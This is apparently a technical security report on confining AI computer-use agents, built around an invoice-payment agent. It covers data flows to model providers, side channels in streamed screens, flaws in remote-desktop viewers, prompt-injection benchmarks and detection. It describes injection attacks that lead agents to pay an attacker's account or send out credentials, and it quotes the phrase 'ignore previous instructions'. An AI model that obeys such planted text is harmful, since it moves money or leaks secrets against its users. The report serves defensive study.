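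The session's network allowlist permits connections to the accounting system but doesn't check the forms the model submits over them. Any filtering has to happen in the accounting system, which can refuse payments above a limit or hold them for approval. The supplier's portal is also on the allowlist, so the model could type company data into a message box there and no network rule would block it.

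The design has to let frames through from the session to the employee, who relies on them to approve the payment in the invoice case. If the attacker has only deceived the model, the frames accurately show the fraudulent account number, but the employee may not know the right one. An attacker who has taken over the browser could display the genuine account number while submitting another. Approval through the live view therefore depends on the machine that the employee is supposed to be checking. A separate approval page that reads the pending payment directly from the accounting system wouldn't have this weakness.

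### Harm without a breakout

The attack doesn't break any boundary, because the agent's account is already allowed to make payments. Escaping from the microVM would be much harder, and an attacker who did so might still need a login to move money.

In Biba's terms, information has moved from something the company trusts little to something it trusts highly. This also happens whenever a human clerk pays a bill, and the company relies on the clerk to check the invoice against the purchase order and the supplier's record. When an agent pays the bill, the company has to put that check somewhere else.

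Lampson's masking rule suggests having the accounting system take the bank details from the company's register of suppliers and letting the agent enter only the invoice number and the amount. A deceived agent might then overpay a genuine supplier, but it couldn't send money to anyone outside the register. This works only if the agent can't edit the register. An employee would have to add new suppliers and confirm changes to bank details, which would use up some of the time the agent saves.

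The low-water mark policy suggests another approach, which is to split the work between two sessions. The first could read the invoice without holding any login and pass on a few fields, such as a date and an amount. The second would hold the login but never see the document, and it would start clean, like Biba's restarted program. The fields still come from an untrusted source, so ordinary software has to check that the amount is a number and matches an order.

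Keeping passwords away from the agent helps prevent theft, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing its access. As VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* explains, most agents carry login tokens, so an attacker who compromises the agent gets the tokens too. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for running agents that use tools over long tasks, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the credential to each request instead, so the agent holds no token to steal. But if an agent is tricked into requesting the wrong payment, the proxy will attach a valid credential to that request too. *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic limits this protection to MCP tools and supported API calls. A browser session normally stays logged in through cookies, which the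 browser has to hold.

Lampson noticed that a service that does its job badly produces wrong results the customer can complain about, while a leak usually leaves no evidence. The real supplier will eventually ask why its invoice is unpaid, and the company can then trace the error. If the agent had instead copied the supplier list to an outsider, the accounting records would look normal.

### Running the tools in-house and the model elsewhere

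The company also has to consider the firms that provide the service. They are the closest match for the owner of Lampson's service, since they receive the data legitimately and the company can't watch what they do with it. Anthropic runs everything in the standard version of Managed Agents. Its *Claude Managed Agents overview* explains that conversation history, sandbox state and the agent's outputs stay on Anthropic's servers until the customer deletes them. The standard version therefore isn't eligible for zero data retention, an arrangement some customers have with Anthropic to limit what it stores.

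In May 2026 Anthropic began letting customers run the sandbox themselves. According to its *Self-hosted sandboxes*, Anthropic puts each new session in a queue, and a program on the customer's machine, called a worker, picks it up. The worker carries out each action Claude requests and posts the result back to Anthropic, where the model still runs.

In the invoice case, the PDF would stay on the company's server, but the worker would send its text to Anthropic as soon as the agent read it. Anthropic promised in *New in Claude Managed Agents* that files and repositories "don't leave" the company's perimeter, which is true only of files the agent never opens. When the agent opens a file, the company keeps the file, but Anthropic receives the contents that the agent reads. The company also gains full control of the sandbox's network connections, although it can give up that control by renting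 the sandbox from a third firm. Cloudflare, for example, offers to run the sandbox, the browser and the egress controls while Anthropic runs the agent loop.

Customers who run the sandbox are responsible for securing it. Anthropic doesn't inspect the sandbox image, and without firewall rules a compromised tool can contact any server. The worker also has a key that lets it collect work from the queue and submit results. Someone who stole that key could probably send false results to the model, and Anthropic says it can't tell when a key has leaked.

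The same documentation contains an example of Biba's problem. A customer can attach a memory store, a set of notes that the agent consults across sessions, and mark it read-only. That setting protects the original at Anthropic but not the working copy in the sandbox. A command the agent runs can alter the copy, and later steps in the session will read the altered version. If that would be harmful, Anthropic advises customers to disable the agent's command line, along with any custom tool that can write to the sandbox's files.

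MCP tunnels, which Anthropic introduced at the same time, let Claude use functions on a company's private network without opening that network to the internet. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to offer a model functions, such as looking up an order. According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, a small program inside the network connects outwards to Cloudflare, and Anthropic sends its requests back through that connection. Vendors call this "outbound-only", but Anthropic's *Architecture and components* makes clear that the term describes only how the connection starts, and the requests travel inwards. A deceived model can therefore call any function that the tunnel exposes and its credentials allow, and the firewall will show only ordinary outgoing traffic.

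Cloudflare can't read the requests, because a second layer of encryption runs from Anthropic to the customer's own proxy. It can still see the timing and size of messages and the network address of the customer's machine. This fits Lampson's description of a channel that nobody designed to carry information. For an invoice agent, it reveals little beyond when the company pays its bills. Anthropic still offers the tunnels only as a research preview. OpenAI has a comparable product, and its *Secure MCP Tunnel* lists separate permissions for creating a tunnel and for using one.

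Anthropic may still receive a company's data when another firm runs the model. Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments* describes a similar option for Claude Code, its programming agent. A company can keep its source code and secrets on its own machines and send model requests to Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic still receives the whole conversation, including every tool result, and stores it so that a developer can resume the session from another device.

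Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta of a newer version in which the customer runs the entire service except the model. The agent loop, credentials and session history are on the customer's machines, and the customer chooses which provider receives the model requests. If the customer has zero data retention with Anthropic, it covers requests sent to Anthropic.

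In *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, Vonk (2026) compared the announcement with the technical documentation but did not run the software. Each request to the model still carries the contents of the files the agent has read, the output of its commands and the pages it has fetched. Vonk concludes that an allowlist limits where an agent can go but not what reaches the model. If Anthropic is the provider, every request also includes identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment, which customers can't switch off. If a safety filter declines a request, a different and possibly less capable Claude model may answer without notice, unless the customer disables this. A company might therefore test how well one model resists injected instructions, then have an invoice processed by a different model.

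### Models and browsers in hardware-protected machines

All of these options leave the model on someone else's computer. Model makers have a commercial reason to keep it there, because anyone who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without paying. Lampson mentioned that a service may need protection from its customer but did not pursue the point. The MITRE report cites the name "mutually suspicious problem" for the case where the service and the customer each need protection from the other.

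In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory to keep the people who run the physical computer from reading it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes how a model maker could use such a machine on a customer's premises. The model maker encrypts the weights and specifies which software may use them. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware produces signed evidence of the software the machine has loaded, a step called attestation. A key-release service compares this evidence with the approved values and releases the decryption key only if they match. The weights then become readable only inside the protected machine and its graphics processor.

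With this design, the company could run the inference endpoint inside its own network. Screenshots of the accounting system would no longer have to go to an outside firm, and the model maker would still keep its weights secret. This would work only if the model maker were willing to supply encrypted weights.

The hardware protects the weights better than it protects the company's data. NVIDIA states that the design offers no defence against a malicious software image from the model provider, or against an application that logs what users send it. Such an image could read every screenshot and try to send copies to the provider. The company would have to use its own firewall to cut the protected machine off from the internet. This would confine the model as well as the browser, as Lampson's transitivity rule requires. If the provider charges by use, some record of usage must still get out,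 and it could leak data in the same way as the bill in Lampson's paper. The company can limit this leak by producing the record itself. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as timing.

A session host could run the browser in the same kind of machine, often called an enclave, so that the host's administrators couldn't read the cookies or the invoice in the browser's memory. For this to protect the employee, the laptop would have to check the attestation before the employee typed a password, and its encrypted connection would have to end inside the enclave. If the host encoded the live view on an ordinary server outside the enclave, its staff could still watch every frame.

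An enclave wouldn't make the browser itself safer. Attestation shows which browser started, but a hostile page may later exploit a flaw in it. The encryption would then hide the attacker from the host's monitoring tools, so the company would need to record activity from inside the session or at its network connection. The agent would also still send screenshots out of the enclave to the model. Unless the inference endpoint has the same protection, its operator can read the supplier's bank details in those screenshots.

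## Laboratory tests of the video stream

A hosted session can block scripts, files and the clipboard, but not the picture, because the employee needs to see it to work. Researchers have measured how much data the picture can carry and how much an outsider can learn from the encrypted stream. They have also found flaws in the programs that display the picture.

### How much the picture can carry

At three bytes per pixel, one uncompressed frame of a 1920 by 1080 screen takes up about 6.2 megabytes, so 30 frames per second come to about 187 megabytes per second. A real stream is far smaller. Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) bandwidth requirements*, a guide to the protocol behind Windows remote desktops, explains that the remote machine sends only the parts of the screen that have changed, and compresses them. Someone editing a Word document receives 100 to 300 kilobits per second,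 depending on the graphics mode, or at most about 38 kilobytes per second.

A chatbot's text needs much less. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran ten fairly small open models and found typical gaps of 19 to 52 milliseconds between pieces of text. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, put the average token (the word or word fragment a model produces at each step) at 4.52 characters. If each piece is one token, text would arrive at roughly 90 to 240 bytes per second.

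Most of the bytes in a video stream describe how the screen looks, so counting them doesn't show how much data someone could deliberately send through it. Google's security firm Mandiant measured that in December 2024 using QR codes. Paganini (2024), in *Mandiant devised a technique to bypass browser isolation using QR codes*, reports that each code reliably carried 2,189 bytes. The format allows 2,953, but the stream's picture quality was too poor for that. Mandiant's prototype achieved about 438 bytes per second, at about five seconds per request.

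| What travels | Bytes per second |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed screen at 30 frames per second | 187,000,000 |
| Full-screen video, compressed | 310,000 to 1,060,000 |
| Word document during editing, compressed | 12,500 to 37,500 |
| Data in Mandiant's test images | 438 |
| Chatbot text | 90 to 240 |
| Idle screen, compressed | about 40 |

At Mandiant's rate, sending a page of 3,000 plain characters would take about seven seconds, or closer to ten in practice because the page needs two images. A 10-megabyte file would take about 6.3 hours. The channel is therefore fast enough for a password, a contract or a list of bank details, but impractical for a large database. A different program might exceed this rate by using more of the many images a video stream can show in five seconds.

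The test assumed that malware was already on the employee's device, as TechRadar's *QR codes can be used to crack this vital browser security tool* points out. Such malware normally receives commands from a web server, and isolation interferes by returning only a picture of the server's page. Mandiant showed that the picture can still carry those commands. But it didn't infect a laptop through the stream, and it still recommended browser isolation against phishing and attacks on the browser. It also found that site reputation checks and scans for sensitive data remained obstacles for an attacker. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2024) cited Mandiant's work in an alert that called isolation valuable and advised organisations to add other layers of protection and test their isolation regularly.

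### Copying from the screen

An employee can copy text from the screen without malware by photographing it with a phone. Photographing a 3,000-character page every five seconds captures 600 characters per second, which is faster than Mandiant's prototype, and text-recognition software can turn the photographs back into text. A program on the laptop can do the same with screenshots. Download controls stop neither method, because no file crosses the boundary.

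The control does slow bulk copying. Suppose a company's accounting system lists 10,000 suppliers, 50 to a page. Photographing all 200 pages would take about 17 minutes at that pace, while a download might take seconds. The photographs would also lack anything the screen didn't show, such as a spreadsheet's formulas or hidden columns.

Some viewer programs store parts of the streamed image on the user's device. Microsoft's guide lists caching there among the ways to save bandwidth. According to SCYTHE, a security company, Microsoft's remote desktop viewer leaves image fragments on Windows machines, and an attacker can reassemble them into screenshots of earlier sessions. Deleting the remote machine wouldn't remove these fragments. A company that expects its laptops to keep nothing should check what its viewer stores.

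*Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that screen light reflected from a person's face during a video call can reveal which application they are using. Using more than 12 hours of video, the system identified which of 28 applications was on the screen with 99.32% accuracy, though it did not recognise the text. Hosting the application remotely would probably make no difference, because the same light would reach the user's face.

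Some companies watermark every frame with the employee's name and the time, either visibly or through small changes to the pixels. If a photograph of the screen is found outside the company, the watermark can show whose session it came from, which may deter employees who know about it. It can't prevent the photograph, and it is lost when someone retypes the text or extracts it with software. It is also a weak deterrent to an outsider who has infected the laptop, since the name on the screen is the employee's.

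Limiting the stream's bandwidth does little to prevent copying, because any stream clear enough for the employee to read is also clear enough for a camera. Microsoft offers such limits for slow networks and for networks that charge by volume. Its sample limit of 10 megabits per second is higher than any figure in its table of typical uses. Limiting how many records each account can view is more useful. If the accounting system shows each account at most 100 supplier records an hour, copying 10,000 through one account takes 100 hours by any method. However, the limit also slows down employees who have a good reason to look at many records.

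### What an observer can infer from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the contents of a stream but not the size or timing of each packet. An internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record both.

In *Activity Detection from Encrypted Remote Desktop Protocol Traffic*, Lapczyk and Skillicorn (2020) collected 2,160 half-minute samples of remote desktop traffic. They trained software to detect five activities: downloading a file, browsing, typing in a text editor, watching a video and copying through the clipboard. More than 97% of its detections were correct, and it found more than 94% of the activities present.

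Individual keystrokes were visible too, because each one travelled in two packets of a fixed size. The remote machine's reply was larger when more pixels changed on the screen. A password field usually shows the same symbol for every character, so Lapczyk and Skillicorn suggested that typing a password might leave a recognisable pattern and reveal its length. They tested Microsoft's protocol, not the one AWS uses for its live view. If a live view sends keystrokes in a similar way, someone watching the network could count the characters of a password the employee types there.

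Recognising people by their typing rhythm is harder. *Impact of Network and Host Characteristics on the Keystroke Pattern* (2020) measured how much a remote desktop connection distorts that rhythm. The test system alone added 12% distortion, slow connections added 15% to 20%, and transferring a file or playing a video over the same connection added 28% to 38%. However, counting keystrokes doesn't require an accurate rhythm.

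Cloud gaming is a closer match for pixel streaming because the remote machine renders the game and sends continuous video. Wang, Lyu and Sivaraman (2025), in *Games Are Not Equal*, recorded 531 sessions of 13 games and built software that identifies the game from the first five seconds of traffic. This works because each game opens with its own animation, which produces a similar pattern of packets every time. The software also estimates whether the player is active, watching or idle. The method also worked outside the laboratory, when the team ran it for three months at an internet provider and checked its identifications against the game servers' logs.

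Once play began, the packet patterns became unpredictable. Fixed sequences are probably much easier to recognise than ordinary work. Chalmers' *Endangered Privacy*, a summary of a talk on a 2025 study, describes a system that identified streamed videos from a collection of 240,000 with 99.5% accuracy. The videos were recordings, which are the same every time, whereas an accounting screen changes with every invoice.

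The connection to the model leaks information in a different way. A chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces as the model produces them, and encryption adds a roughly constant number of bytes to each piece, so an observer can estimate the length of the text in each piece. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an attack that reconstructed 27% of responses and identified the topic of 53%.

McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tried to recognise a single topic from packet sizes and timing. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeated each version 100 times, and mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained software to pick out the money-laundering questions. For 17 of the models, the software scored above 97% on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 100% is perfect detection.

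McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or didn't answer. One fix adds random text to each piece to disguise its length. In a test on a model hosted by Microsoft, it lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or judged that the remaining leak was probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that another method sends several tokens together, so that an observer learns only their combined length. In McDonald and Bar Or's tests, groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models.

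Agents leave more varied traces because they use tools. A web search, for example, produces one burst of traffic for the results and another for the summary, while generating an image produces a pause and then a large burst. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, distinguished five kinds of agent behaviour with 94.1% accuracy and 50 individual agents with 86.7%. They also guessed people's occupations from the agents they used. For 49 real participants, the correct category was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for random guesses among the 12 categories.

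Pouryousef and colleagues examined teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, including coding, research and contract analysis. They identified the task from traffic between the agents and the model with up to 90.7% accuracy. When they could see only one agent's traffic, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised.

If an employee uses a chatbot through an isolated browser, the small pieces of text travel between the remote browser and the chatbot's servers. Someone on the employee's Wi-Fi sees only the video stream, so isolation moves this leak to another part of the network. However, the picture changes a few words at a time as the answer appears, so the video traffic might reveal a similar pattern, but these experiments didn't test that.

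### Flaws in the programs that display the stream

FreeRDP, an open-source viewer for Microsoft's protocol, had several flaws in 2026 that could let a malicious remote machine attack the laptop displaying its screen. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describes one in *CVE-2026-44421* (2026). The viewer cut a rectangle down to the maximum size before checking it, then copied the picture at its original, larger size. The extra data overwrote neighbouring memory, which could crash the viewer or let an attacker run code on the laptop. NVD lists three more memory errors in *CVE-2026-23531*, *CVE-2026-23534* and *CVE-2026-26955*.

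Cybersecurity Help's June bulletin, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Microsoft Remote Desktop Client* (2026), lists at least 11 flaws in Microsoft's own viewer, which also had problems. K7 Labs (2026) describes one that an attacker can exploit when a user connects to a malicious server. STAR Labs, another security firm, describes two more in separate entries from June and September, both titled *Remote Desktop Client*. Each flaw has a severity of 8.8 out of 10, and neither entry reports any exploitation.

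| Viewer | Flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| FreeRDP | CVE-2026-23531 and CVE-2026-23534, in picture decoding | Version 3.21.0 |
| FreeRDP | CVE-2026-26955, a memory overflow | Version 3.23.0 |
| FreeRDP | CVE-2026-44421, in copying stored pictures | Version 3.26.0; NVD recorded the flaw on 29 May 2026 |
| FreeRDP for Windows | CVE-2026-67305, in the clipboard | Version 3.29.0; published 1 August 2026 |
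| Microsoft | CVE-2026-44799, exploitable by a malicious server | Update of 9 June 2026 |
| Microsoft | CVE-2026-47289, a memory overflow | Official fix, June 2026 |
| Microsoft | CVE-2026-78463, a code injection | Official fix, September 2026 |

*CVE-2026-67305* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the clipboard flaw a severity score of 9.4, the highest among the flaws with a published score. When the user pastes, a malicious server can exploit the flaw by sending more data than the viewer asked for. A company that streams only pixels and switches off the clipboard should not be exposed to it.

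A webpage doesn't control the stream directly, so an attacker would normally need a second flaw, in the remote browser, to exploit one of the picture flaws. This list doesn't apply directly to AWS's live view, which runs inside the employee's browser and uses a different protocol. If the live view's decoder had a flaw, the local browser's sandbox would be a further obstacle. Companies that use Microsoft's viewer or FreeRDP need to update it as promptly as they update a browser.

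### What changes outside the laboratory

Most of the traffic experiments gave the observer an easier problem than a real network would. Pouryousef and colleagues told their software which models or tasks were possible and when each interaction began and ended. They also recorded the agents' traffic on the machine running the experiment, where it wasn't affected by internet delays or competing traffic. Small changes made recognition harder. Adding instructions around the user's question cut accuracy in identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. Accuracy in identifying the task fell from 83% to 52% when the software was tested on teams of agents organised differently from those it was trained on.

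Rare topics cause another difficulty, because even a small error rate produces many false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or estimated how their software would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. It scored 90.1% in the original test for GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, but in a million conversations, 100 of them on the topic, it would find five and raise about 450 false alarms. For 17 other models they projected 20 correct detections and no false alarms, but they extrapolated these figures from much smaller tests and collected the data before providers introduced fixes.

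An observer also needs access to the right part of the network and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, so the method is more plausible for an internet provider or a government than for a casual thief. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) adds that the classifier gives only a probability and doesn't identify the program or person responsible.

Mandiant's measurement can't show how often criminals use such a channel, and a severity score doesn't measure how often anyone exploits a viewer. Laboratory results also can't be used to predict how many employees will photograph their screens, because that depends on how many have a reason to and whether they can get the same information more easily, for instance from an old spreadsheet in their email.

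## Experiments on agents that read hostile screens

A hosted session keeps a page's code off the employee's laptop, but the agent still reads the page, and the text on it can change what the agent does. Researchers test this by planting instructions where an agent will find them and counting how often it follows them.

### Where hostile content enters

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, describe an agent that works from screenshots as a function that chooses the next action:

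aₜ = π(p, hₜ, xₜ)

The model π receives the prompt p, which contains the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It also receives the history hₜ of earlier screenshots and actions, and the current screenshot xₜ. It returns an action aₜ, such as clicking a button. An attacker who controls part of the page turns xₜ into an altered screenshot x′ₜ, and succeeds if

π(p, hₜ, x′ₜ) ∈ A_mal

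where A_mal is the set of actions that depart from the user's request. In the invoice case, the prompt asks the agent to enter a supplier's invoice, the altered screenshot shows a false note about changed bank details, and A_mal includes typing the attacker's account number into the payment form. Nothing in the function depends on where the browser runs, so moving the browser to the cloud leaves the model's choice unchanged.

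The altered screenshot becomes part of the agent's history at the next step. The agent might read the invoice at step 3 and fill in the payment form at step 9, when the screen shows only the company's accounting system. A filter that examined only the step 9 screenshot would find nothing wrong, so any check has to examine each screenshot as it arrives.

Hostile text can also arrive in the prompt, if someone persuades the user to paste it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to read a file of AWS credentials and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training a model to distrust webpages doesn't help here, because the instruction comes from the user. Anthropic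 concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would reliably stop such an attack.

Du and colleagues consider two attackers: one who can add content to someone else's site, such as a seller uploading a product photo, and one who owns the site and controls the whole page. A supplier who uploads an invoice to a shared portal has about as much power as the seller. Either attacker can test an attack on a publicly available agent until it works before publishing it.

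### How the benchmarks work

Three benchmarks from 2025 established the usual design for these tests. WASP runs the agent on working websites built for testing, including a discussion forum. The attacker is an ordinary user who can publish posts but can't change the site itself. OS-Harm adds safety tests to OSWorld, a collection of everyday desktop tasks. It covers prompt injection, harmful requests from users, and agents that misbehave without any attacker.

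RedTeamCUA combines websites with a desktop operating system, so text on a website can lead to an action on the desktop. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) tests a defence on adapted versions of WASP and RedTeamCUA, and shows what such an attack looks like on the screen. In one example, a colleague in a chat program replies with a malicious instruction, worded as something the agent must do before it can finish its real task.

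Studies define a successful attack differently, which can change the score a great deal. WASP's rate of 58.3%, quoted in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026), counts attacks that got the agent to take an intermediate step. It would include an agent that opened the attacker's link and then stopped without sending any money.

These scores also come from older models. RedTeamCUA's attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 60% against Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's own browser test, the attack success rate fell from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for its successor, Sonnet 4.6.

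Saban rewrote the published attack techniques by hand from the papers' descriptions to test whether they still worked. The test sites included a bank, a shop and an HR portal. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, for example by opening a web address or typing an ID number planted in the attack. Excluding a bank task whose correct answer changed during the experiment, none of the 140 attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded. With 140 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%. In a smaller set of runs, Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks even when its prompt told it to follow any instructions on the page.

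Saban attributes most of the difference to wording. The earlier attacks often used text that software had refined through repeated trials, and four of the six papers Saban audited tested models that are no longer available and didn't publish that text. The resistance didn't extend beyond the browser. When Saban put hand-written instructions into the skill files that a coding agent loads, the best method succeeded in all 40 attempts against the same Sonnet 4.6. A company whose agent both browses and writes code therefore can't assume that an agent that resists attacks in the browser will also resist them when coding.

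### Current success rates

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on one with 464 participants, who made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if it caused a harmful action and concealed it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which an outside attacker normally can't.

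Anthropic reported in May 2026 that single attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. When attackers had 100 attempts and revised the attack after each failure, they succeeded 5% to 6% of the time.

A newer Gray Swan benchmark uses 1,804 attacks from the company's contests and covers 37 scenarios, including data theft and unintended payments. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that attackers succeeded against that model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with up to 15. The successes were concentrated on graphical desktops, where the 15-attempt rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, had a 15-attempt rate of 9.2% across the benchmark, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

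Small differences between such scores mean little because the tests keep changing. The Decoder reported a 15-attempt rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 at its launch in July. The rate was 4.8% by September, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and began including answers from the older models that replace Opus 5 when a safety filter declines a request. OpenAI uses different tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions hidden in content succeeded against the three GPT-5.6 models in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts.

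The strength of the attacker matters more. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with injections that a deployed browser agent had met on real websites. The study ran 1,024 tasks in a sandbox and defined in advance what counted as reaching the attacker's goal. When an injection failed, one AI model reviewed the agent's run to find out why, and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts. The original injections succeeded on 2.05% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.49% against GPT-5.5. Rewriting raised these rates to 30.66% and 65.23%. Against five other models, the rewritten injections succeeded on between 78.81% and 95.41% of tasks.

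Many of those goals only required the agent to give a false answer. When the attacker wanted to change something in an application, as in the invoice case, the rates after rewriting were 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5. A real attacker wouldn't see the company's agent fail and couldn't reset the task to try again. So the rewriting is best understood as practice on the attacker's own copy of a similar agent, and some attacks that worked there would fail against the company's agent.

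| Test | Model | Success on one attempt | Success with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5% to 6% after 100 |
| Gray Swan's newer benchmark, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 |
| Gray Swan's newer benchmark, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 |
| BrowseSafe++, rewritten injections | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% within 64 |
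| BrowseSafe++, rewritten injections | GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% within 64 |

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 on graphical desktops with Shade, an attacking program from Gray Swan that learns from its results. Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts, in two of the 14 scenarios. A coding test on the same model shows how much the success rate depends on the attacking program. Across the same 40 scenarios, an older version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and a version with longer training succeeded in 56.87%. In both coding runs, Shade succeeded only when a safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, the kind of substitution Vonk described.

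### Why small rates matter over many exposures

If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s = 0.1% and n = 100, this comes to 9.5%. The measured figure for Opus 4.7 was lower, at 5% to 6%, even though the attacker could adapt. This is probably because the attempts weren't independent, since attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed easily in others.

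The same effect is clearer in an older model. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded.

The average number of successes is the number of exposures multiplied by the success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes that agents summarise. At a 0.1% success rate, the attacker would average one success without choosing a target. Many of those agents may run the same model with similar prompts, so an email may well fail everywhere or succeed in many places at once.

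### How common injections are on the web

An agent's exposure depends on how many hostile pages it meets. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 typical phrases, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions", and checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 1.2 billion web addresses. Searches of two other indexes, Censys and Shodan, brought the total to 15,387 injections.

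In the Common Crawl result, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection. An agent that opened 50,000 random pages a month would meet about five such pages a year. More than half of the 15,387 injections were meant to disrupt automated readers, usually by asking for nonsense such as a list of random numbers. Thousands of others were meant to stop AI systems from reusing the site's content or to reveal that a visitor was a bot. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's instructions, and none of the categories covers payment fraud.

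These figures are a rough minimum for the injections an agent could encounter on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues could detect only explicit text with known wording, so they missed injections in images and most injections in other languages. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and serve the archive's crawler a harmless page. Most importantly for the invoice case, the archive holds few pages behind a login, such as a supplier's portal, and no emailed invoices. An attacker trying to divert one company's payments has no reason to put the instruction on a public page.

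In the study, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, so simple filters could catch most of the common ones. The injections also tend to stay online. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already had an injection in that copy.

Chen and colleagues instead collected injections from agents in use. Between September 2025 and September 2026, filters flagged more than a million of the pages that a deployed browser agent had read, and three AI models then agreed that 58,036 of those pages contained an injection. This shows that working agents encounter injections, but they don't report how many pages the agent read in total, so the rate can't be calculated from these figures.

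### Detecting an injection in a screenshot

Du and colleagues built SnapGuard to check each screenshot before the agent acts. It looks for two signs of an attack. One is an unusually uniform picture. At each pixel, SnapGuard measures the gradient ∇x, which shows how sharply the brightness changes there, and then calculates how much the size of the gradient varies across the screenshot:

φ(x) = E[‖∇x‖²] − (E[‖∇x‖])²

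E stands for the average over all pixels. A normal page mixes text, photographs and buttons, so φ is high. Du and colleagues found that malicious content tends to reduce this variety. SnapGuard flags a screenshot if φ falls below 4,450, a threshold they set so that this check alone would flag about 5% of harmless images. A plain accounting form also has little variety, so the check would probably flag harmless forms more often than harmless news pages.

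The other sign is text that tells the agent to act. SnapGuard copies the screenshot, inverts every nearly white pixel in the copy, and runs text recognition on both versions. Pale grey text on a white page becomes legible in the copy because the background turns black and the text stays pale. Text in exactly the same white as the background cannot be recovered. SnapGuard then searches the recognised text for prompts to click something, requests for credentials, invitations to follow a link, and orders to override the user's task.

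The test used 2,185 malicious samples from eight kinds of attack and 948 harmless ones. Averaged over the eight kinds, SnapGuard caught 66% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless images. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.75. GPT-4o, a much older model than those in current use, caught 55% of the attacks with no false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.71. SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image on an ordinary processor, nearly all of it for text recognition, and GPT-4o took 14.5 seconds.

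These averages combine very different results. SnapGuard caught about 80% of the pop-up, message and email attacks in the VPI-Bench benchmark, but only 13% of the attacks in one set of manipulated shopping screenshots. Its false-alarm rate was 14% on harmless screenshots and 4% on harmless pictures with text in them. The 14% rate is the relevant one for a computer-use agent. If one page in 124,000 contained an injection, SnapGuard would raise about 17,000 false alarms for each hostile page, and would still miss that page about a third of the time. A company could hardly stop the agent at every alarm, but it might use SnapGuard only on outside documents that lead to a payment.

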